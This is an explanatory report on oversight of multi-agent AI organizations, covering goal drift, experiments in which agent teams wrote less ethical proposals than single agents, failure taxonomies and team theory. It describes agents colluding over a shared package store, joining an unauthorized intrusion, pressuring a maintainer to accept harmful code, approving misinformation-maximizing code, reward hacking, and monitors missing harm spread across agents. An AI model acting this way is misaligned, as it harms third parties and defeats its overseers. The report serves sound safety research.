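# Information structure in AI-run organizations and the detection of misalignment

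## AI-run organizations, goal drift and what an overseer can see

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over many steps. It opens files, runs commands, writes messages and chooses its next step based on the results. An AI organization is a set of such agents that have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. This definition follows *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, which compares simulated consultancies and software teams with agents working alone.

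The common goal matters to the definition. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each of several simulated users a separate agent and had the agents share things such as a budget or a group food order. Group outcomes were worse in all four environments than when one agent served everybody. Those agents had different principals (the people or bodies that agents act for), and much of their trouble came from reconciling what those principals wanted. The members of an AI organization share one principal, and the worry is that they may no longer be working for it.

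In an AI-run organization, each agent sees only its own part of the work. The overseer is the person or system responsible for noticing when an agent or the organization has gone wrong, and usually sees only a selection of what the agents produce. Whether anyone notices a fault therefore depends partly on how the organization routes information. Economists had studied this subject in human firms for decades before anyone built a team of language models.

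### Organizations of agents in late 2026

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the largest well-described example, in which 1,000 agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. All the agents ran an early version of one model from the AI company Anthropic. They started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas already proved. One agent, the lead, had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts. The other 999, the helpers, had instructions to expect work from the lead and to ask it about unclear tasks. No researcher steered the work, though the surrounding software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

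Martin calls this a toy experiment, and in one respect it was an easy case for oversight, because the agents' work could be checked more reliably than most businesses' products. The agents wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so a grader could accept or reject each submission without trusting whoever wrote it.

Commercial deployments are mostly smaller and keep people closer to the work. *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge* (Gölles, 2026) describes nine agents that prepare meetings, qualify sales opportunities, draft quotes, monitor existing customers and write content. Only Gölles talks to customers, and everything passes through Gölles before it goes out. According to InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026), agents at OpenAI wrote all the code for an advertising product while engineers managed them. In a press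 release of November 2026, the start-up Skyfall AI claims to go further, running three acquired businesses with an AI "CEO" and a team of specialist agents under a human owner who sets the direction.

### How work and information move

Usually, an agent called the orchestrator splits a task into parts and sends a description of each part to another agent, called a sub-agent. Each sub-agent does its part and returns a result, often with a short account of what it did. The orchestrator then combines the results. It normally reads only what the sub-agents returned, not the hundreds of steps they took.

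Agents work this way because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, its context window. Instructions, messages, opened files and the agent's own earlier steps all have to fit inside it. Anything outside it does not affect the next step unless the agent looks it up. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) says that for an agent, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist."

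Agents therefore rely heavily on shared files. In the Fermat run, each agent had its own branch in Git, a system that stores every version of a set of files, and all of them used one database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports a first complete proof after 11 days of largely autonomous work, but Martin adds that early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and that a shared graph of which statements depended on which solved the problem. In the small organization that Gölles runs, every agent has a file that sets out its role, an inbox and a board file that it keeps up to date. In *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski (2026) describes replacing a long-running agent when its context window is nearly full. A new agent starts, the two exchange the information they need to, and the old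 one stops.

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) compares the context window to bounded rationality, the term that the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon used for people's limited attention, memory and capacity to calculate. On this view, the way an organization divides its labour determines what it can perceive as well as what it does. The comparison seems right, though limited. A sub-agent with a narrow task description may be unable to tell whether its part serves the larger purpose, and an orchestrator that reads summaries cannot tell how the sub-agents reached them. The human at the top can have even less information. Anthropic mentions teams in which one agent's only job is to decide which messages to batch and pass up to people. Those people see only what that agent selects unless they open the underlying threads themselves.

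### Misalignment and goal drift

Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer or the principal intended, whether or not the agent conceals it. It can result from goal drift, a gradual change in the goal that an agent in effect pursues, away from the one it was given. In an example from *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), an agent needs a literature review to complete a research project and may come to treat the review as its main goal.

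Length of work alone does not seem to cause drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested two altered versions of a long task. In one, a single message repeating the same token (a word or piece of a word) replaced the long middle phase, and drift was low. In the other, the user's messages stayed but repeated random sentences replaced the agent's own replies, and drift was higher. The report concludes that agents drift mainly by continuing the pattern in their context. Newer models resist drift better. In a simulated stock-trading job, the recent models in *Inherited Goal Drift* held to their assigned goal under pressure to abandon it. But when the experimenters placed the record of a weaker, already drifted agent in their context, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it. Members of an AI organization constantly read one another's records, so it is reasonable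 to infer that drift can spread through those records, though the experiment did not test this.

Three situations call for different kinds of oversight. In the first, an agent may conceal its aim and behave well wherever it expects inspection, so an overseer cannot rely on its reports. This is possible in principle. Waites cites 2024 work in which researchers deliberately trained deceptive "sleeper agents" whose behaviour survived safety training.

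An agent may also drift from its instructions without detecting the change. Its records then show no decision to depart from the instructions, and its reports accurately describe work that nobody requested. Questioning the agent is of little use, because the work is correct under the agent's current interpretation of the task. An overseer would do better to compare the work with the original instruction.

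Finally, a team's output may be misaligned even if no member is. In the software teams studied by Shen and colleagues, agents solved their subproblems in isolation and none tracked the ethical goal for the whole system. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns more generally that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad results for the group. An overseer who inspects the members one at a time could therefore miss the problem.

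Drift can also be isolated, affecting only one agent, or common, moving many agents in the same direction at once, for example because they are copies of one model or all read the same misleading file. An agent that drifts alone stands out to an overseer because its neighbours behave differently, but in common drift the neighbours have changed too. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an extreme case of agents going astray together. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another discovered a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. Over some 70,000 messages, they formed false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them, and 700 of the agents joined an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

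### What it means to detect drift

Suppose two organizations have the same agents, roles and tasks, but one has drifted. The overseer receives the same kinds of material from both: finished work, summaries, test results, and perhaps a few randomly chosen logs. Detectability is how well the overseer can tell from that material which one has drifted.

Sound organizations sometimes produce poor results, because tasks vary in difficulty and a model given the same task twice may do it differently. A poor result is therefore weak evidence of drift. An overseer can detect drift only when it changes what they see by much more than the ordinary variation, and the theory of teams can be used to quantify this comparison. False alarms count as well as misses, since an overseer who declared every organization drifted would never miss a case but would not distinguish drifted organizations from sound ones.

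How easily an overseer can detect drift therefore depends on what the overseer can observe. In the Fermat run, the grader would reject a helper's false proof at once, but if a helper spent hours proving again what another had already proved, every submission would pass and the grader's verdicts would not reveal the waste. The run also had an automatic filter that checked each command and file edit in advance and a separate monitor that reviewed every action afterwards, and one of these might have caught the duplication. Most users have less access. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) notes that the user of an agent system deals with its output and can observe the individual agents only partly or indirectly. The size of the harm is also a poor guide to how visible the drift will be. A change in the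 tone of the reports may be obvious and trivial, while a skewed assumption in a financial projection may be costly and leave the reports looking the same.

### Who should know what, and who should decide

In economics, an information structure specifies what each person observes or is told before acting. Economists have asked which information structure serves a firm best, given that attention is scarce and messages take time, and which member should then make each decision. These questions are linked because leaving a decision to the person on the spot saves a report to superiors, but that person may not know what other departments are doing. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) traces the study of management with distributed information to work such as Roy Radner's 1992 review of the economics of hierarchy. Imas and colleagues cite a line of research that runs back through Jacob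 Marschak and Radner's 1972 book to Oliver Williamson's 1967 work on the limits to firm size.

Giving every agent all the information is not always best, even when sharing it uses no resources. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had agents running on ten language models trade under different disclosure rules. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 realized 94.6% of the maximum gains when each saw only the ranking of the others' values and costs, but 64.1% when each saw the exact figures. In a two-party exchange of goods, the same change raised the gains of agents running GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%. The agents were told to maximize their own gains, and the loss in the auctions came from the prices they held out for. A team with one goal should not have this problem, though it may well have others, such as context windows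 full of irrelevant text.

Most of the theory predates AI organizations by decades and describes firms made of people. Classic team theory also assumes that all members want the same thing, which goal drift puts in doubt. Newer work does not always fill the gap. The model of Imas and colleagues includes AI workers, but it represents coordination by its effect on how output grows with size and does not specify the internal hierarchy, so it is of little use for studying who sees what. How far the older results apply depends on how AI agents differ from employees.

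### How AI members differ from employees

A firm can run as many copies of one model as it will pay for, which makes capable staff abundant. The copies share the same weights, the numbers that training produced, so a weakness in one is probably a weakness in all. Drift shared by all the copies therefore deserves more attention here than in a human firm, where people tend to be wrong in different ways.

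AI agents can message each other cheaply. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a 1,000-token report costs four cents to write and less than a cent for each agent that reads it. But if each of 1,000 agents sent one such report to all the others, the reading would cost about $8,000, and every agent would have to read roughly a million tokens. Copies of an agent can in principle also hand over their complete working state, including files and context, whereas a person handing over a job leaves out much that they never put into words. Imas and colleagues emphasize this advantage but concede that current teams of agents still lose context at handoffs.

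An AI-run organization can keep complete logs, because everything an agent reads and writes is text or data that a computer can store, whereas no human employer has a transcript of every conversation between its staff. But the logs can be too long for one person to read. The 1,000-agent Fermat run produced about two billion tokens of output, which would take one person roughly fifty working years to read at 250 words a minute, counting a token as three quarters of a word. Software can also enforce limits on access that human firms leave to rules and good faith. Waites points out that an agent with no route to a document cannot consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives. This argument holds only if there really is no route, and the evaluators in July 2026 wrongly believed there was none.

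Much of the economics of the firm concerns pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal, which have no obvious counterpart for agents because agents draw no wages and have no careers. According to Xian and colleagues, an agent's incentives come from the reward function that its designers specify. An agent has no job to protect by hiding a mistake, but it is not necessarily candid. Anthropic describes current agents as prone to confabulation (making things up) and reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the task). The lack of a career also affects accountability, meaning an identifiable party's duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. An agent can write the explanation, but a person or a company has to bear the consequences.

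Lastly, an overseer can rerun a task by starting a fresh copy of the agent from the same files and instructions, changing one thing, and comparing the results. A manager can't do this with an employee, who would remember the first attempt. Erdogan and colleagues used this method when they ran each model through the same 90 trading markets at three levels of disclosure. A model's output varies from run to run, so one repetition proves little and the overseer may need several. The overseer also needs everything the original run depended on, so if a sub-agent acted on a customer's reply or a live web page, someone must have saved a copy.

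## Experiments comparing teams of agents with single agents

To test whether teamwork changes agents' behaviour, an experimenter can give the same task to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. The agents all have the same training, so a consistent difference in the results must come from how the work is organized. Shen and colleagues made this comparison on 12 tasks, each with a business goal that conflicted with somebody's welfare.

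### Tasks and grading

In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy writing a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each includes a temptation to commit the kind of misconduct a regulator had alleged in a real case. In one, a regional bank wants 25% more profit from consumer lending within 18 months. The bank mentions in its request that the most profitable customers often come from lower-income households and certain minority communities, because they extend their loans, refinance and pay late fees. The team's managers, specialists and "interns" exchanged emails in rounds, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to simulate their discussion before writing, so it was also prompted to consider several viewpoints.

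The other two tasks were software projects. In the news task, the agents had to write a program that picked the 50 articles that would attract the most views, and the experimenters had given false stories higher expected view counts. In the hospital task, the program had to choose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. A project manager agent divided the work into tickets for coding agents, which approved one another's work.

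Seven language models from several developers graded the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7, separately for business value and for ethics. The ethics grade measured only adherence to the published constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. Shen and colleagues scored the software without a judge, by running each finished program on data the agents had not seen and counting views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis.

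### What the teams produced

With Claude Opus 4.1 in every role, teams on average served the business goal better than single agents but scored lower on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a seven-point scale. Refusals explain part of this gap, because single agents declined more requests and a refusal receives the highest ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points.

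Shen and colleagues report that, on the bank's request, the single agent scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business on a scale from 0 to 1, while the organization scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes for customers' financial health instead. The organization proposed using low-income zip codes to find customers, steering them into repeated refinancing, and documenting compliance in case regulators asked.

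Language models that act as judges may reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also recruited people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals a mean of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The model judges gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. The human ratings are decent support for the main result, though each proposal had only one rater, and the raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics.

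None of these scores measures how easily an overseer would notice the problem. The graders read finished work using a rubric that directed them to ethics, and the experiments did not vary how much of the work they could see. A reader with such a rubric would probably notice the zip codes in the bank proposal. One run of the news task suggests how someone who reads only reports could miss a worse result. The team's documentation set the goal of minimizing misinformation, but its ranking code prioritized the articles with the highest misinformation scores. False stories made up 88% of its recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. One agent had written the documentation and another the code, and neither could see the other's work.

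An overseer would not have found the fault by reading only the documentation, but would have seen it at once by running the program on labelled articles. Misalignment can also be hard to distinguish from incompetence in a case like this, because someone who reversed a sign in a formula by mistake could produce the same code. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that failures of capability can cause failures of alignment.

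### How the constraint disappeared

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the teams behaved differently. When a manager agent split a task, any constraint it left out of the subtasks tended to be lost, and the constraint lost was the ethical one. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents that searched the web or projected revenue did their tasks without raising any. In the news task, the program combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 single-agent runs, but relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50 team runs.

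Some agents objected by email, but their objections rarely reached the final proposal. Colleagues busy with their own subtasks ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the objectors, so the agent that compiled the proposal heard mainly from those who had gone along. An overseer who sampled the emails might have found a warning that was missing from the proposal.

When one agent proposed an unethical strategy, others added caveats or a compliance section instead of opposing it, and the strategy stayed in the plan. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models helpful to users and, as a result, accommodating to other agents. The softened plan can look more responsible than a blunt version, so the human raters had instructions to give no credit for careful phrasing.

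Reviewers in the software teams mostly ran existing tests and approved the ticket. In one run of the news task, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked the ranking agent to approve it. The ranking agent had already built a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make each agent less careful, and they compare this to diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group each leave a duty to the others.

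These explanations are less certain than the gap itself, because they come from reading transcripts afterward. They are still plausible, and Shen and colleagues found that simple review-based interventions did not close the gap.

### Newer models and different structures

Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent, gave quite different results. The table shows the teams' average ethics score minus the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

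| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Hospital | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The teams' business advantage in the consultancy shrank too, from 0.550 to 0.062. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap did not change. The conflict between goals emerges only as the programming proceeds in both the news task and the hospital task, but the gap closed in the hospital task, so the late conflict alone does not explain why it persisted in the news task. These scores are averages, and a few Opus 4.5 teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two consultancy scenarios, a car plant and an election campaign.

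Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly had none. The GPT results are only partly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, which left little room for a team to do worse, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails correctly. Anthropic's constitution may also be the wrong standard for a competitor's models, so Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models again with a rubric drawn from OpenAI's own specification. They again found differences in only some scenarios, including a 1.4-point difference on the bank's loans.

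The structure of the organization made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with hierarchical, flat, hub-based or random structures. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both the ethics and business scores. The proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more, and even a few of them reduced an organization's ethics score without a matching gain for the business. If drifted agents act like agents with bad instructions, a few of them could make a mostly sound team's work less ethical, though the experiment did not test drift.

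The choice of model seems to affect how misaligned the output is much more than the organization chart does. The chart could still matter for detection, because a hierarchy and a flat team might write equally bad proposals but leave very different evidence, in different places, for an overseer to find.

### Failures in ordinary work

Teams also fail at tasks with no ethical conflict. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, or full records of runs, from seven systems built on large language models (LLMs). The tasks were mostly programming, mathematics and general assistance. Six experts first studied about 150 traces and identified 14 types of failure, a classification known as MAST. After its labels were found to agree well with the experts', a language model labelled the whole collection.

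MAST sorts failures into three categories. Its published shares add up to about 44% of failures for system design, 32% for "inter-agent misalignment" and 24% for checking the result. "Misalignment" here means that agents work at cross purposes, which they can do without departing from the principal's intention. The most common individual failures were repeating finished steps (15.7%), acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), not recognizing that the task was complete (12.4%) and disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%).

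Agents ignored a colleague's input in only 1.9% of the failures and withheld crucial information in 0.85%. This seems to conflict with the transcripts of Shen and colleagues, where unheeded warnings are prominent, but the two groups probably counted different things. Agents solving mathematics problems have little occasion to raise ethical concerns. Under MAST, a system also fails only when it misses its assigned objective, so a proposal that pleases the client but exploits borrowers would count as a success. Cemri and colleagues also warn that withheld information, ignored input and lost context can look alike in a trace, which makes the small percentages uncertain.

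The two studies agree on checking. In MAST's traces, many verifiers confirmed only that the code compiled or that no unfinished notes remained, even when they were told to check thoroughly. One team of agents, ChatDev, wrote a chess program that passed its reviews but did not follow the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev while keeping the same model. Adding a step that compared the product with the original high-level objective improved the success rate by 15.6%. Clarifying the agents' roles, including giving the agent playing chief executive the last word, improved it by 9.4%.

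The failure rates of 41% to 86.7% do not show how often current systems fail, because the models tested were of the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some types of failure also depend on how the system stores its work, so an overseer should look for different faults when agents keep separate contexts. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), lost conversation history and repeated steps occur only when agents share a process. Separate contexts worsen other problems, such as a lead agent failing to ask for clarification, or a request changing in scope before it reaches the agent that carries it out. They also create new problems, such as one agent having a capability that no other agent discovers.

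*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, re-sorts MAST's failures using organization theory. It argues that any system of several agents with a goal must solve the same basic problems, whatever its members are made of, and that MAST's 14 failure types fit those problems "almost perfectly". The fit is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the economics of firms to AI, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because categories broad enough to cover every human organization will accommodate most failures after the fact. Predicting new failures from an organization's design would be a more demanding test. The paper claims only that the problems carry over to AI agents, and says that which solutions are feasible for them is still to be discovered.

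### Group size and conformity

Newer models still have difficulty working in teams. In Anthropic's experiments of August 2026, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running on the other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%.

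Here the team as a whole had the same information as the single agent, but lost accuracy in combining it. Anthropic notes the same failure in human groups, where people discuss what everybody already knows, and a member with an unusual fact either keeps quiet or gives up once the others agree. An overseer who saw only the final vote might take the agreement for strong evidence. Knowing what each member knew before the discussion would help the overseer more.

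Copies of one model also make similar choices without any discussion. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with job requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117. Together the agents brought the system close to a standstill, whereas one agent behaving this way would have been a nuisance. As in common drift, none of them would have stood out.

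*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise reports conformity and behaviour resembling collusion among agents that had no instructions to conform or collude. It also reports that safeguards on individual agents alone could not prevent these patterns. If so, an overseer needs to measure the group as a whole, for example by checking whether the agents' decisions are more alike than they would be if each worked independently.

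The effect of group size varies with the task. In Shen and colleagues' software projects, Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight agents all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent, so most of the drop occurred between one agent and a team. With Opus 4.5, ethics scores fell as teams grew to eight agents.

Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes that entered the common version fell steeply as groups grew, because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely touching one another's files, and only Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of its changes. Telling the agents that one of them was the chief executive made little difference. Agents that stay out of one another's files may be worse at oversight, since they have little reason to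 read those files and notice faults.

Comparisons between teams and separate agents also have to account for how much work each does. In a search for security flaws, a team of 45 cooperating Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents were confined to. Within those parts, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

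The largest of these efforts, the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, shows that a large team can finish difficult work. According to Martin, it used one third of the output tokens of the earlier effort by dozens of agents and produced a proof one seventh as long. But the two teams used different models and tools, and there was no single-agent condition. Writing a formal proof also involves no temptation like the bank's. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the gap that Shen and colleagues found persists in the models of late 2026.

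### How errors spread

Researchers describe the pattern of who communicates with whom as a team's topology. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with several such patterns. Independent agents do not communicate. In a centralized team, findings pass between an orchestrator and its workers. In a decentralized one, agents debate in rounds. To compare errors, it divides the team's error rate by the single agent's:

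A = E(team) / E(single)

A value above 1 means the team makes more errors than a single agent would, and a value below 1 means it makes fewer.

A simple calculation shows why the topology might matter. Suppose ten agents each do a different part of a task, each part goes wrong 2% of the time, and one bad part spoils the whole. If nobody checks the parts, the team fails with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and A is about 9. If an orchestrator reads every part and catches three quarters of the errors, the chance of a surviving error falls to 0.5% per part, the team fails about 5% of the time, and A drops to about 2.4. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves bounds on this kind of amplification. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) explains that a larger team is no safer here because the agents work on different parts, so none of them duplicates another's work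 in a way that could expose a mistake.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the orchestrator catches a steady share of them. Neither assumption would hold if the agents drifted in the same way. An orchestrator that runs on the same model as the workers and shares their drift may catch almost none of the errors that matter.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also quotes measured amplification factors from the scaling study, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams. These factors do not mean that the teams gave 17.2 and 4.4 times as many wrong answers. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a team can fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time. The scaling study also uses the term "error amplification" for a separate, easily confused measure of the extra computation that coordination failures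 cause. The ordering of the topologies is more useful than the exact figures.

Other experiments complicate the case for a central orchestrator. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) traced how much of a team an error reached over time. In centralized teams, the error spread quickly and reached the whole team. In decentralized teams, the fitted rate of spread was little more than half as high (0.37 against 0.67), but the error still reached 98% of the system by the end. A hub can evidently stop an error because it sees all the work, but if it accepts the error, it passes it on to every agent that relies on it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* cites further studies in which hierarchies withstood faulty agents better than flat discussion did, and in which moderately sparse communication worked best.

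Each team procedure may also have its own typical failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents had to settle on a probability. When agents criticized one another's estimates, they gave up a correct minority view under pressure to agree. When they worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident answer without checking that earlier ones had supplied evidence. These are single cases, but they suggest that an overseer might first check debating teams for abandoned dissent and sequential teams for unsupported claims passed from one agent to the next.

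*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* reports that the scaling study's statistical model for predicting performance, fitted to 180 configurations, explained about 37% of the variation in held-out test data. Topology is at most one of the factors behind that 37%, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that structure alone had little effect.

### Incidents outside planned experiments

Several real incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved groups of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and found that some agents had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes two more. During a British government safety test, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs, and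 one pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human hackers had Claude break the operation into harmless-looking subtasks, which they gave to other Claude agents.

In both the spying campaign and the consultancy experiments, the agents doing the work could not see what it was for. People hid the purpose deliberately in the spying campaign, whereas in the consultancies it was lost through ordinary delegation. Anderson cites research in which a monitor that followed each agent separately missed harm that an attacker had spread across several agents. That result applies to both cases, because each record may look innocent on its own.

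Anderson concludes from the incidents that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. The experiments by Shen and colleagues are better evidence for this than the incidents, which had no control group. Agents in the Hugging Face attack justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing it, which suggests that the group made matters worse. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The attack is also weak evidence of how well ordinary oversight would have worked, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those evaluations.

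## Who knows what: the theory of teams

Experiments on particular teams rarely show which messages an organization could do without, or what an overseer would lose if the agents stopped sending them. The theory of teams, developed by economists, is a general model of what members of an organization need to tell one another. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed building the theory step by step from a very simple kind of organization, and he and Roy Radner developed it fully in their 1972 book. According to Radner (2018), the members of a team share interests and beliefs, but they control different decisions and may have different information.

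This assumption rules out misalignment, but the theory describes exactly how a loyal organization would behave, and an overseer needs that description to recognize when an organization departs from it.

### The model

The model starts with a state of the world, meaning everything that affects the result and that the team does not control. The members do not know the state, but they agree on how probable each one is. Each member observes something about it and then acts, and the state and the actions together determine one payoff for the whole team. A decision rule specifies in advance what a member will do for each thing it might observe. In the notation of Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, the team's expected payoff is

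Ω(η, δ) = Σ p(s) · u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(s)))

Here s is a state, p(s) is its probability, ηᵢ(s) is what member i observes in that state, δᵢ is that member's decision rule, and u is the payoff. The sum runs over all states. The list of observations, η, is the information structure. For an AI agent, ηᵢ corresponds roughly to what enters its context window, and δᵢ to the model and its instructions.

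Messages matter in this model because they change what members observe before acting. The basic restriction is that a decision cannot depend on information the decision-maker does not have. Arrow (1982) calls this informational feasibility in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*.

Finding the best set of rules is hard because the best rule for one member depends on everyone else's. A simpler test is whether any member could raise the team's expected payoff by changing its own rule while the others kept theirs. If none could, the rules are person-by-person optimal. The best rules always pass this test, but worse ones can too. For example, two agents that both save their work in a clumsy file format may pass, since either would make matters worse by switching alone. Varaiya notes that, with a finite number of states, certain convexity and smoothness conditions ensure that only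 the best rules pass.

The value of an information structure, V(η), is the team's expected payoff under it when everyone uses the best rules. If the structure costs C(η), its net value is V(η) − C(η), and a message is worth sending only if it raises V by more than it costs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives developers the same rule, that an agent should send a message only if its expected value exceeds its cost in tokens. It advises against messages that repeat earlier information or that the recipient does not need for its current task.

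The theory works best when all members observe the world and then act at the same time. If one agent's action changes what the next one sees, as when a coding agent edits a file that another then opens, even a problem that looks simple may have a complicated solution. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* mentions a proof that finding the best rules is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast for every large team. Designers of real organizations can therefore use the theory to reason about small cases, but they usually cannot use it to calculate the best structure.

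### An example with two agents

Suppose that two agents each write one chapter of a manual. Each has studied its own subject and knows how technical the chapter should ideally be, θ₁ for the first chapter and θ₂ for the second. The two ideal levels are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 stands for an average level. The agents choose the actual levels, a₁ and a₂. Readers dislike a chapter at the wrong level, and they also dislike a jump between chapters, so the team wants to minimize

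L = (a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)²

If the agents exchange no messages, agent 1 knows θ₁ but only that a₂ will be 0 on average. Its best choice is halfway between θ₁ and 0, so a₁ = θ₁/2, and agent 2 likewise chooses a₂ = θ₂/2. Each chapter then misses its ideal level by half of its θ, which adds 1/4 per chapter to the expected loss. The jump between the chapters adds 1/2, so the total is 1.

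If each agent tells the other its ideal level, the best choices are a₁ = (2θ₁ + θ₂)/3 and a₂ = (θ₁ + 2θ₂)/3. Each of the three differences in the formula is then one third of the distance between θ₁ and θ₂ and contributes 2/9 to the expected loss, which falls to 2/3. The two messages together are worth 1/3, and if they cost more than that, the agents should not send them. If only agent 1 sends a message, the expected loss is 5/6, so each message is worth 1/6.

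These figures are for agents that make perfect use of what they know, which language models often fail to do. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built decision problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified for each a set of facts, all necessary and together sufficient. Across eight models, spreading those facts over a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one agent. The rate fell a further 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in source documents.

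Some of the loss came from the questions agents asked. On the financial problems, a coordinator that questioned one member at a time did worse than a procedure in which members took turns, and the difference was largest when one member held nearly all the facts. The coordinator asked that member narrow questions, and the member answered them without volunteering the rest. Under team theory, the member's message would include those facts from the start. An overseer questioning an agent could make the same mistake, even if the agent is entirely cooperative.

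In principle, one agent with all the information can do at least as well as any team, since it could work out what every member would have done. But *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which applies Marschak's model to pairs of agents, found a few cases in which the pair did better. A single agent may have everything it needs in its context and still answer badly. The theoretical value of a message between AI agents is therefore only a benchmark, and the actual value has to be measured.

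### What an overseer sees when one agent drifts

Now suppose agent 1 has drifted towards technical writing and adds b to the level it would otherwise choose. Without messages, it writes its chapter at level a₁ = θ₁/2 + b, and the team's expected loss rises by 2b². An agent that mistook the ideal level for θ₁ + 2b would do the same.

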